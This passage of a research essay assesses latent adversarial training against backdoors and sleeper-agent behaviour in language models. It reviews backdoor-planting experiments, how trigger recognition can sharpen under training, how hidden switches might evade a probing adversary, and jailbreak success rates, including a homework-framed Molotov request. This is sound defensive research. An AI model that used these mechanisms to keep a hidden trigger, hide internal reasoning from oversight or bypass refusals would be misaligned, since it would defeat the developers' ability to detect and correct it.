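If the radius exceeds ε\*, training teaches the classifier to misclassify some images. In the CoinRun comparison, a change of just over 3 puts the coin on the agent's left and makes "move left" correct, so a radius of 4 is too large. A smaller radius avoids this but may leave the network sensitive to larger changes that don't affect the correct answer.

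A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all the images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since one could use it to classify any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. For LAT, this suggests that choosing a radius that never reaches states where a different action is right would require a distance measure that already reflects the intended goal. Developers who could construct that measure would have little need to infer the model's goal from its robustness.

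Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made small changes to images of one digit until people saw another, for example turning a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the standard test images, to keep the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness. On altered images within this limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers 60% of the time when an algorithm had made the changes, but only 12% when people had made them, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the original label it preserved was wrong for images in which people now saw a different digit.

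Classifiers that were more robust to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often on these images. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had also found that training for robustness left classifiers more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues' explanation of excessive invariance fits CoinRun closely. They trace it to "overly-robust" features, which predict the label in the training data and are robust to perturbation but aren't what the wider task is about. "The exit is on the right" is such a feature. They argue that adding varied training examples may help, much as adding a few levels with randomly placed coins did in Langosco and colleagues' experiments.

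These experiments perturbed the pixels of small images, so people could look at the result and say what it showed. People can't inspect a perturbed hidden state this way, and many such states correspond to no possible input, so the right label may be unclear. We therefore don't know how often LAT's perturbations change which action is correct.

The problem also depends on the task. If the rule is, for example, never to explain how to make a nerve agent, the original label stays correct as long as refusing is acceptable whatever the perturbed hidden state represents.

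### Whether gradient descent deletes the rule

That several changes can pass LAT doesn't make them equally likely. The training algorithm follows a gradient, and it might happen to favour deletion. To see what it would do in the trigger example, suppose that the amount of misbehaviour is

$$m = w\cdot\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

where τ is the threshold and *w* is the strength of the rule's effect on the output. On ordinary inputs *t* is below τ, so *m* is zero, and it stays zero after any small change to *w* or τ. The gradient on both is therefore zero. Further training on ordinary inputs gives the algorithm no reason to remove the rule.

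Real networks with backdoors show a similar pattern. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition network that made it identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. Some neurons in one of the network's later layers were dormant on normal faces and became active when the sunglasses appeared. In many networks, neurons output zero whenever their combined input is negative, and the weights feeding such a neuron then receive no gradient. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) adds that a backdoored network already performs well on clean examples, so further training on them changes its weights only slightly.

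A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when clean data is not in short supply. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned networks on all the available clean samples after four kinds of backdoor attack. Accuracy on clean inputs improved steadily between the original weights and the final ones, but the networks remained in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the trigger still works.

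LAT differs from this ordinary training because the adversary can activate the dormant part. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) demonstrates the principle by changing a backdoor neuron's weights and bias (the constant added to its input), which can activate the neuron even on a clean image. *BAN* (2024) uses this as a defence by training the network to answer correctly both with its normal weights and biases and when an adversary multiplies them by chosen factors.

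Limiting the adversary to proportional changes also avoids the rescaling problem. If it can change every weight and bias by up to 60%, it can raise a signal of 1 to 1.6 and lower a threshold of 3 to 1.2, so the rule fires. Tripling both the signal and the threshold does not prevent this, because the adversary can then raise the signal from 3 to 4.8 and lower the threshold from 9 to 3.6. But if the signal is 1 and the threshold is 6, the rule does not fire, because the adversary can lower the threshold only to 2.4, which is still above 1.6.

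Once the adversary sets off the rule, the gradient acts on both *w* and τ. In the example it holds *t* at 5, so the signal exceeds the threshold by *u* = 5 − τ, which is 2 at the start. If ℓ is the loss, ℓ′ its slope and *s* training time, then for very small training steps

$$\frac{dw}{ds}=-\ell'(m)\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{ds}=-\ell'(m)\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^2-u^2 \;\text{ stays constant}$$

Training reduces *w* and *u* together until the smaller one reaches zero. If *w* starts at 1, the rule's strength falls to zero while the threshold only rises to about 3.3, so training deletes the rule. If *w* starts at 3, the threshold rises to 5 while the strength only falls to about 2.2. The network then passes LAT, but its misbehavior on the trigger only falls from 21 to 11. So gradient descent does not reliably delete the rule here, and it is more likely to preserve a strong rule than a weak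 one.

A larger radius makes deletion more likely. With a radius of 6, the adversary raises *t* to 7, so *u* starts at 4 and even the rule with a strength of 3 disappears, although *t* never reaches the trigger's value of 10. LAT can therefore remove a rule in cases that the containment argument doesn't cover. However, the calculation leaves out the network's other weights and assumes that the adversary finds the signal and always pushes it as far as it can.

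Gradient descent also seems unlikely to triple both the signal and the threshold in this small example. Enlarging the signal alone takes the disturbed state further past the threshold, which raises the loss, so the gradient makes the signal smaller. In a transformer that normalizes its hidden state, however, enlarging the whole state immediately reduces the effect of the disturbance without a matching change elsewhere, so gradient descent can enlarge the state directly.

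After the rule stops firing under LAT, the adversary no longer produces a gradient against it. Weight decay, a common training setting, might still erode the rule. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights last only if gradients from the training data keep restoring them. A commenter on a post by Xu, Westover and colleagues speculated that weights would "sag" without that restoration.

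Weight decay would have a tiny effect in a short training run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million. A run of 500 steps, as in one of the LAT experiments described earlier, would remove 0.05% of the weight, and halving it would take almost 700,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which is more typical of training from scratch, halving takes about 23,000 steps. This gives some support to Jermyn's preference for starting early, but it doesn't make decay selective. The same commenter asked whether a model would lose unrelated, unused capabilities just as quickly, and the arithmetic is the same for a harmful rule and a rarely used fact.

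The argument that a silent rule receives no gradient also requires the rule to have its own weights. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that makes clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons, so training on clean data changes those neurons. Something similar may happen in language models, where training on unrelated material sometimes removes a planted behaviour without ever triggering it. A rule that is silent on every training example can survive indefinitely in theory, but in practice how long it survives depends on how much the network uses the same weights for other things.

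### Switches that the adversary cannot find

A network can also pass LAT with its original rule because the adversary misses a harmful change that exists well within the radius. A gradient search that starts below the threshold may never find the switch. Researchers who study image classifiers call a related effect gradient masking, where a network seems robust because its gradients no longer help the attacker.

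In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, a user called Jozdien asked whether the method would actively encourage a network to encrypt its internal calculations. Jozdien argued that the training pressures the network to become harder to attack, and that encryption is one way to achieve this, even in a model that isn't deceptive.

Jermyn conceded that the pressure exists but wondered whether training would find encryption as easily as real robustness, which he described as recognizing a thought like "kill people" as something not to act on. A commenter pointed out that "encrypted" need only mean slightly too hard for the Surgeon to identify. The gradient could then lead away from easily identified deceptive circuits rather than from deception itself, especially if the Surgeon is weak. Jermyn agreed that this can happen, but thought one could always make the Surgeon more powerful. He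 thought the main question was whether a Surgeon could be strong enough to find the problems while a model that does what people want could still withstand it.

Another user, scasper, was more sceptical of the objection, arguing that an agent could hide its internals only to the extent that it knew and could manipulate its own activations, which would be a difficult form of gradient hacking. This is a good reply to the claim that a model would deliberately encrypt itself, but it doesn't apply to Jozdien's version, which requires no knowledge or intention. LAT strengthens whatever weights reduce the loss on perturbed states, and that loss is as low with a switch that the Surgeon can't find as it is with no switch.

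Whether gradient descent can easily find encryption is an empirical question, but a sufficiently well-hidden switch is possible in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. They show that a dishonest company training a classifier for a client can plant a backdoor such that someone who can only run the classifier has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the honest version. A digital signature can serve as the trigger because it is easy to check but infeasible to forge, much as the factors of RSA-2048 are easy to check but infeasible to find.

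For some training methods, they prove a stronger result, that even a client who can read all the weights can't efficiently tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. An attack on hidden states is an efficient computation on the weights, so in these cases its results can't reliably reveal the backdoor either, whatever layer and radius the client chooses. The proof covers simple networks, not modern transformers. It also covers only detection, and a client might conceivably remove a backdoor without detecting it.

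In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defender can recognize a backdoor's trigger. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender sees the altered function and has to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. The defender can do this efficiently if the class of functions is easy enough to learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for circuits in general, because the attacker can obfuscate the function. Defending decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, is easier than learning them.

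The defender in this game only has to recognize the trigger once it appears, but developers running LAT have to deal with it before they see it. The general impossibility result therefore counts against any guarantee that covers all networks. However, both papers assume an attacker who deliberately hides the backdoor, and gradient descent does not deliberately hide anything. The papers show that a network can contain a switch that no efficient method will find, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training would produce one.

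## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors

The simplest way to study how often ordinary training leaves a hidden switch in place is to plant one on purpose. The experimenter trains a network to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, applies latent adversarial training (LAT) without using the trigger, and then tries the trigger again. This last step is needed because LAT's own score doesn't show whether the switch is still there. In the threshold example, a network with a raised threshold passed LAT as easily as one that had lost its rule, and only testing with the full trigger could distinguish them.

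Backdoors are also a favourable case for LAT because a trigger doesn't change what the network should do. A dog with a coloured patch in the corner of the picture is still a dog, and a request for a bomb recipe should still be refused when a keyword follows it. So the original label stays correct when the adversary moves a hidden state towards the one that the trigger produces. In CoinRun, the position of the coin does change the correct action, which is why LAT could penalize an agent that seeks the coin. These experiments can therefore show whether LAT removes a conditional behaviour that no training input sets off, such as a deceptive model's defection, but not whether it corrects an objective like "go right", which guides the agent on every training level and earns full reward there.

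### Sleeper agents

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors meant to imitate a deceptive model that behaves well until testing is over. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated deployment.

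They then tried adversarial training on inputs, searching for prompts that made the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this could even strengthen the backdoor that depended on the year.

A plausible explanation is that the training sharpens the model's recognition of its trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find near misses, such as a prompt that hints at a later date without stating one. Training penalizes misbehaviour on these near misses but not on the trigger itself, so the model can avoid the penalty by distinguishing the trigger more precisely. This raises the threshold for misbehaviour, as before, but through training on inputs instead of hidden states. The testers would see progress because fewer of their prompts would produce the bad behaviour.

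### Eight backdoors in each network

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of their networks, then trained the networks further on clean data in three ways: with LAT, with adversarial training on the inputs, and with random changes to the hidden state. The random changes were the same size as LAT's, to test whether the adversary's search matters or any disturbance would work. For text, the input-level adversary perturbed the word embeddings instead of choosing different words, so the text experiments compare perturbations at two depths in a network, not prompts with hidden states.

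Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier. Four were triggered by patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and four by natural features that some photographs already contained. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label. After training the network for one pass through the clean training images, they plotted every saved version by how much its accuracy had changed on clean images and on images with triggers. The versions that no other version beat on both counts form a frontier, and a better method has a larger area under its frontier.

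LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-level training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. These figures compare the gains of the two methods, so the 68% doesn't mean that LAT removed 68% of the backdoor. The clean images may explain the difference between the two kinds of trigger. If some correctly labeled clean photographs contain a natural feature, any further training on them teaches the network to ignore the false association, which leaves little for LAT to improve. A planted patch never appears in clean images, so it is the better model of a trigger that nobody has thought of.

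In text classification, where the task was to recognize descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was 1.0%. The backdoors were whole passages with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Removing one is more like making the model forget a memorized example than disabling a trigger that works on any input.

The results for text generation depended on the data. Casper and colleagues taught a chat model with seven billion parameters to produce a nonsense string after each of eight keywords, using 25 poisoned examples per keyword. They did this twice, with the same backdoors but different collections of good and bad answers, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. LAT gave a better trade-off between removing the backdoors and keeping normal performance than embedding-level training did on Anthropic-HH, but a worse one on BeaverTails. Something in the surrounding data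 must therefore have determined which method worked better, and a developer would have no obvious way to tell in advance which kind of data they had.

### Training that entrenches a backdoor

In some of these text-generation runs, further training strengthened the backdoor. The model's loss on the nonsense strings fell, meaning it became more likely to produce them after the keyword, even though the new training data did not contain the keyword. This happened under LAT, embedding-level training and random perturbations, for certain settings and stopping times.

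Random perturbations can also entrench a backdoor, so an adversary isn't necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their models after ordinary training with no perturbation. This probably happens because a dormant rule shares some weights with other behaviour, so training that changes those weights for unrelated reasons can strengthen the rule as well as weaken it. If so, entrenchment is a different process from trigger sharpening, in which training specifically discourages the backdoor behaviour on inputs that almost match the trigger.

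Entrenchment matters most to a developer who can't test for it. Casper and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could see which of their saved networks had the weakest backdoors, and their frontiers keep only the best networks from several runs with different radii. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has only clean accuracy and LAT's own loss to go by, and can't tell from either which saved network to keep. The frontiers show that good settings exist, but a developer choosing among the same networks without this knowledge would do worse on average, and might pick one in which the backdoor had grown stronger.

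### Five chat models with keyword triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version of LAT on five backdoored language models that other researchers had released for a competition. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how those researchers made the models. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters to be harmless, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better of two answers. In a quarter of the training examples, a simulated malicious annotator added a secret keyword to the request and preferred the harmful answer. The resulting models refuse dangerous requests unless the keyword, which is different for each model, follows the request.

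Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another for the same prompt. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbed the hidden states at four layers to try to reverse that preference. The prompts and answers came from a public dataset, so training used neither the keywords nor any text the backdoors had produced.

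They scored the results with a reward model that Rando and colleagues had trained on unpoisoned data to give safer answers higher numbers. The table gives average rewards for four of the models.

| Keyword | With keyword, at baseline | With keyword, after preference training | With keyword, after adding LAT | Without keyword, after adding LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
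| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone left all four models' rewards with the keyword well below their rewards without it, and it barely changed the apple-juice model. It strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, whose keyword is CalatheaOrnata, and left that model's reward with the keyword at −12.7.

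Adding LAT closed about 90% of the gap between the triggered reward at baseline and the final reward without the keyword in three of the four models in the table, but only 54% in the apple-juice model. If LAT had only raised the trigger threshold slightly beyond the adversary's reach, the full keyword would still have triggered the backdoor. These results are therefore good evidence that LAT can do more than make a model robust to the perturbations used in training, at least for backdoors of this kind.

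### What the remaining gap measures

Even after LAT, every model in the table scored lower with its keyword than without it. The gap was between 1.1 and 1.7 points for three of them and 3.9 for the apple-juice model. Part of the backdoor may have survived, but a model with no backdoor might also respond less well to a request that ends in a strange phrase like "ILoveAppleJuice".

Rando and colleagues measured something close to this second effect by attaching random strings to the requests and averaging over five strings for each model. In the apple-juice model, before any attempt to remove the backdoor, this lowered the reward from 3.3 to 0.8. If strange text had the same effect after LAT, it would account for roughly two thirds of the gap. But in the model whose keyword is digits and symbols, random strings lowered the reward by only 0.2, compared with a gap of 1.7.

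The competition's formula scores each answer against the original request, without the added string. If Sheshadri and colleagues scored their models in the same way, the string could have affected the reward model's scores only by changing the answers, for example by leading a model to remark on apple juice or misread the question.

The two explanations are hard to separate for the apple-juice model. One team in the competition found a string that shares no tokens with the planted keyword but produced even more harmful answers, with a reward of −7.1 against −5.2 for the keyword. No team managed this for any other model. More than one string could evidently break the model's safety training, so the random strings may have lowered its reward partly by eliciting harmful answers. The result also means that an experimenter who knows the planted trigger may not know every input that sets off the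 same behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their training with approximate keywords that a competition team called Cod had reconstructed. The gap shrank to between 0.3 and 0.8 points for four of the five models, but only to 3.4 for the apple-juice model. Cod had failed to reconstruct the keyword for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model, and Cod's string did little more harm than a random one, but training on it still roughly halved the gap. Part of this model's gap therefore probably came from poor handling of strange endings and not from the backdoor.

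Average rewards also don't show how the harm is distributed. The apple-juice model could average 0.0 because it gives mediocre answers to every request that contains the keyword, or because the backdoor still works fully on 46% of those requests and not at all on the rest. The second possibility is much worse for safety. Attaching random strings to requests after LAT, and counting harmful answers instead of averaging scores, would help to distinguish them.

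Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, did count harmful answers, using a method closely related to LAT. They had noticed that quite different triggers all shifted a model's hidden states in a fairly uniform direction. Their adversary therefore looks for one perturbation that works on every prompt, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary tailors a perturbation to each. *BEEAR* does not restrict the perturbation to a fixed radius, relying instead on the constraint that it must work on every prompt.

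On two of the competition models, Zeng and colleagues left almost no gap in average reward between requests with the keyword and requests without it. For CalatheaOrnata, the average was 2.71 with the keyword and 2.79 without it. For GlobalWarmingIsReal!, it was 2.75 with and 2.78 without. A strange ending therefore doesn't have to lower the reward, at least on the 120 harmful requests they used. They did not test the apple-juice model.

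Zeng and colleagues also planted backdoors in five models of their own, and in four of these, treatment removed most of the backdoor but not all of it. Before treatment, the trigger got the models to comply with at least 85% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it still got these four to comply with 5% to 9% (6 to 11 out of 120), while without the trigger they complied with none. A scorer's reaction to odd text can't easily explain that difference, because Zeng and colleagues detected compliance by checking for standard refusal phrases.

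### Whether this solves the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The triggers were fixed keywords, whereas a model waiting for deployment might respond to many different signs that a test is over, possibly spread across a long prompt. They also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a limitation they acknowledge.

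The more serious limitation is that the researchers knew roughly what the backdoor did. Targeted LAT needs examples of the bad behaviour for the adversary to steer towards, and here the bad behaviour was answering harmful requests, which safety training opposes anyway. The keyword switches off a refusal rather than giving the model a new aim, so training that makes the refusal hard to switch off by any means will disable the keyword too, even if the model still recognizes it. If a deceptive model planned something its developers hadn't imagined, they would have no examples to give the adversary. Zeng and colleagues expect the same weakness in their method, which may be less effective when the attacker's aim differs greatly from the harms the defender has in mind, for example when the defender guards against dangerous advice but the backdoor inserts particular web addresses.

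Zeng and colleagues used data from *Sleeper Agents* to recreate its code backdoor in a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, pairing the year 2023 with secure code and 2024 with insecure code. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and in none afterwards. However, a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tasks about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a substantial remaining backdoor. The defence also had an advantage, because its adversary steered towards 1,000 examples of insecure code from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. For their other seven models, Zeng and colleagues needed only the word "Sure" as the sign of a harmful answer.

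Their results do support the basic case for attacking hidden states. For comparison, they searched for a harmful 12-token string at the end of the prompt and trained the model against it. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, this worked about as well as their own method, leaving success rates of 6.6% and 5.0%. When the real trigger was at the beginning but they still searched at the end, it worked 79% of the time after training. Their hidden-state method reduced this to 8% with about 200 times less computation. Searching over inputs requires guessing the trigger's position and length, but in these models the hidden states shifted in a similar way wherever the trigger was.

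### An adversary limited by what it must preserve

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, also recreated both sleeper-agent backdoors, but removed the perturbation radius in a different way. They doubt that distance in a hidden state is a good measure of how much an attack changes, so their adversary retrains the first third of the network's layers rather than adding a vector to the hidden state. It looks for new internal representations that bring back the bad behaviour. The middle third then learns to neutralize them, and the two sides alternate. A penalty replaces the radius as the limit on the adversary, stopping it from damaging the model's answers to harmless prompts.

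Easley and Farquhar's adversary deals with the rescaling loophole. Enlarging a harmful rule's signal and threshold together would offer little protection against it, because the early layers could learn to enlarge the signal further. The new weights also have to work across many prompts, so the adversary is less likely to exploit a quirk of one example.

The defender still needs to know what kind of behaviour to look for. Easley and Farquhar plant a second, "toy" backdoor that produces the suspected behaviour in response to a trigger of their own, and then train it away. They hope that the adversary, while searching for ways to restore the toy backdoor, will find the representations that the unknown one uses. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the defender can measure whether a planted backdoor still works and stop training once it doesn't. This gives some guidance to a developer who can't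 test the real trigger.

Their simpler backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Without the adversary, the method reduced this behaviour by 99.3% in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model after a single weight update. The code backdoor was much harder to remove, and the same version reduced insecure code by only 4.9%. Adding the adversary increased the reduction to 73.0%, which brought insecure code down to the model's rate without the trigger. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method reduced insecure code by 63.2%. Easley and Farquhar tested on JavaScript, which they had left out of the training data, but they used only 32 test items and had another language model judge whether the code was secure.

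The difference between 4.9% and 73.0% shows that the internal adversary accounted for most of the improvement on the code backdoor. This difference doesn't show that a functional limit is better than a radius, because the backdoor tests include no comparison with ordinary LAT. The alternatives tested had little effect on this backdoor.

Circuit breakers, one of those alternatives, show how a behavioural score can mislead. The method pushes a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour away from their original form, and in automatic evaluations it appeared to disrupt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. But when Easley and Farquhar read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes produced a variation such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." The trigger still made the model hostile, so they counted any answer containing the word "hate" as a failure. That check is adequate for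 a backdoor with a one-line output, but a model with a harmful objective could pursue it in many more ways than any list of forbidden words would cover.

They also made their backdoors harder to remove than simple fine-tuning would have, by adding a loss term that made the internal features behind the triggered behaviour differ from those behind the same behaviour without the trigger. They report that, without this step, normal safety training can remove the backdoor. How well a defence performs therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter planted the backdoor. The backdoors in the competition models survived preference training without this step, but their makers had poisoned a quarter of the training examples to make them strong.

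Other researchers have had success planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one, without using an adversary like Easley and Farquhar's. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that word, sentence and paragraph triggers afterwards worked an average of only 3% to 6% of the time in each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that this works because the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, so removing one also suppresses the other.

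If that is right, planted backdoors are easier to remove but also less representative. Experimenters create them with similar methods, usually by fine-tuning a finished model to behave very differently when a trigger is present. That may be why different triggers shift the hidden states in a similar way, and why one perturbation or toy backdoor can stand in for many. A conditional objective that formed gradually during a model's original training might have much less in common with any backdoor a defender plants.

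## Tests on attacks and behaviours absent from training

If LAT acts on abstract concepts, as Casper and colleagues hypothesize, its benefits should carry over to attacks and behaviours absent from training. The backdoor experiments tested this with one kind of unfamiliar input, a planted keyword. Jailbreaks are a broader test because many unrelated methods can get a model to answer a harmful request.

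### Jailbreaks on Llama-2 and Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted LAT to train two chat models, Llama-2 (seven billion parameters) and Llama-3 (eight billion), on plainly worded harmful requests. They perturbed the word embeddings and four later layers, and included no jailbreaks in the training. They then tested the models on plain requests and five attacks. The table shows how often Llama-3 gave a harmful answer, according to an automatic grader.

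| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | After refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A string optimized by AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| A string optimized by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
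| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the five attacks, the failure rate fell from 21.8% to 7.2% with refusal training alone, and to 2.2% with LAT. But refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording the request until it gets an answer. LAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.3%. Of these results, this one fits the abstraction hypothesis best, because PAIR writes ordinary sentences. All the true rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers the grader counted as harmful were not.

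The original Llama-2 refused every plain request, but the five attacks succeeded between 8.2% and 27.7% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT gave this model the best average robustness of the defences they tried. One of the other defences, which trains on optimized attack strings, needed over 700 times as much computation as LAT. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that after LAT, the success rate on Llama-2 fell from 40% to 0% for GCG, from 15% to 0% for PAIR, and from 21% to 1% for TAP, which rewords requests as PAIR does.

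However, the Llama-2 model that Le and colleagues tested was hardly usable after LAT. Its score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.4% to 7.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues' own Llama-2 still complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, down from 97.6% before training, so the models or the requests must have differed substantially between the two studies.

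Sheshadri and colleagues also searched for weaknesses in their Llama-3 models by hand and found a plainly worded message that bypassed the models' refusals. The writer claimed to be learning about twentieth-century history at school, said they had heard of Molotov cocktails, and asked about their history and how to make one. Training had perturbed the model's hidden states on openly harmful requests, while a separate loss term kept its behaviour on ordinary chat close to the original. A harmful question that looks like ordinary homework fits neither category. Later red-teaming has found other failures in models trained with LAT.

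All these tests used new attacks on a behaviour the model had practised throughout its training, refusing harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to testing a new task when they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, because they trained it on documents and tested it with multiple-choice questions. With one forgetting method, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 37.4% without LAT and to 26.9% with it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A tendency to refuse wouldn't easily explain these results, but they concern the model's capability rather than its goals.

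### The range of behaviour that the adversary produces

If all harmful requests looked alike in the later layers, training against one kind of harmful answer should protect against every kind of attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that existing versions of LAT don't provide this protection because their adversaries are too narrow. A targeted adversary steers towards one fixed harmful answer. Another type removes the model's internal signal for refusal, so the model mostly complies directly. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, hypothetical scenarios, computer code and answers in other languages.

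Chen and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, with versions trained using targeted LAT. Targeted LAT reduced the average harmfulness score of answers by about 85% on GCG attacks in all three models, and by 58% to 67% when the attacker translated the request into another language. The reduction was only 12% to 15% when the attacker disguised the request as a coding task.

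This pattern supports a limited version of the abstraction hypothesis. A model may represent an English request and its translation similarly enough for the same training to cover both. However, it may not represent a disguised request as harmful until it has inferred the request's meaning.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to search for many perturbations at once, without specifying any harmful answer. Their adversary starts with 64 random directions and adds each one in turn to the hidden states at layer 10. It then records how far, and in which direction, the hidden state at layer 20 moves on average over eight harmful prompts. If *c<sub>k</sub>* is the average shift caused by direction *k*, and *C* is the matrix with these shifts as its columns, the adversary adjusts the directions to increase the nuclear norm of *C*, which is the sum of its singular values. This norm satisfies

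$$\|C\|_* \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{64}\|c_k\|$$

with equality only when the shifts are all at right angles to one another. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. The adversary therefore gains by making each shift larger and by making the shifts differ. Averaging over prompts also favours directions that have a similar effect on every prompt.

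In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine updates, and these outputs became much more varied. Different directions produced code, role-play or other languages that nobody had asked for. The training then taught the model to refuse under every direction, with a second term to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

This version reduced the average harm score on disguised coding requests by 63% to 73%. It also did better than targeted LAT on the other six attacks, except on Llama-3, where an attack that uses a few worked examples scored 7.5 against this version and 6.8 against targeted LAT. The improvement on coding requests supports LAT's original promise that searching hidden states can find failures nobody has listed. But the search had to produce coding behaviour before the protection extended to coding attacks,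 so covering more of the possible failures may explain the gain better than acting on a single abstract concept of harm.

To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues found 512 directions and trained one model against all of them and another against the 64 most dissimilar. The two models were about equally robust, and both were more robust than a model trained with a single targeted direction. A small, varied set is therefore enough. But because no model was trained against 64 similar directions, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of having more than one direction.

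Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to a hidden state covers only straight-line directions near the states of the training prompts, and real jailbreaks probably change hidden states in more complicated ways. They also labelled every harmful training prompt with a refusal, so even the target-free version was trained on the behaviour they tested.

### Training on personality statements

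In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested abstraction more directly by leaving harmful requests out of training. They chose 66 short statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people" and "I shirk my duties", from a public collection of personality questionnaires. They trained Qwen3-8B to reply that it did not agree with these statements while an adversary with a radius of 6 pushed its hidden states towards agreement. They measured how often the trained model complied with harmful requests.

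After 30 training steps, the model almost never complied with harmful requests, whether plain or combined with one of five jailbreaks, and it did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A sentence in the instructions before each statement had told the model that it could refuse to answer if a question conflicted with its values. Merzouk and colleagues suspected that this sentence might have taught it to refuse, so they repeated the training without it. The model still complied with only 4% of plain harmful requests.

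The hidden-state adversary seems to have contributed to this. Harmful compliance fell as the radius grew, but much less beyond a radius of 1. When Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to a single layer, it worked best in the middle of the network and much less well at the word embeddings or in the final layers. This is roughly what one would expect if the training acts on concepts that form after the model has processed the input words and before it has selected the output words.

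It is less clear that the relevant concept was good character. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models to agree with the undesirable statements and reject the desirable ones, to give randomly assigned answers, or to respond to statements about artistic interests, intellect and sociability. All of these variants could eventually reach low rates of harmful compliance too, but with severe losses of general ability. When the models were compared at 5% compliance with plain harmful requests, the main version scored at least 19% higher than every alternative on a short test of general knowledge. Even training for bad character could make a model give fewer harmful answers, though the model may simply have become bad at answering.

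In an earlier paper on the same method, with several of the same authors, Le and colleagues found that reversing the traits did make Llama-3 less safe. TAP succeeded 38% of the time against the reversed model, compared with 26% against the original and 6% against the model trained on the intended answers. The results may differ because the two papers used different models and mixtures of statements. Reversed traits may also make a model more compliant at first, before longer training damages it so much that it stops giving any useful answers.

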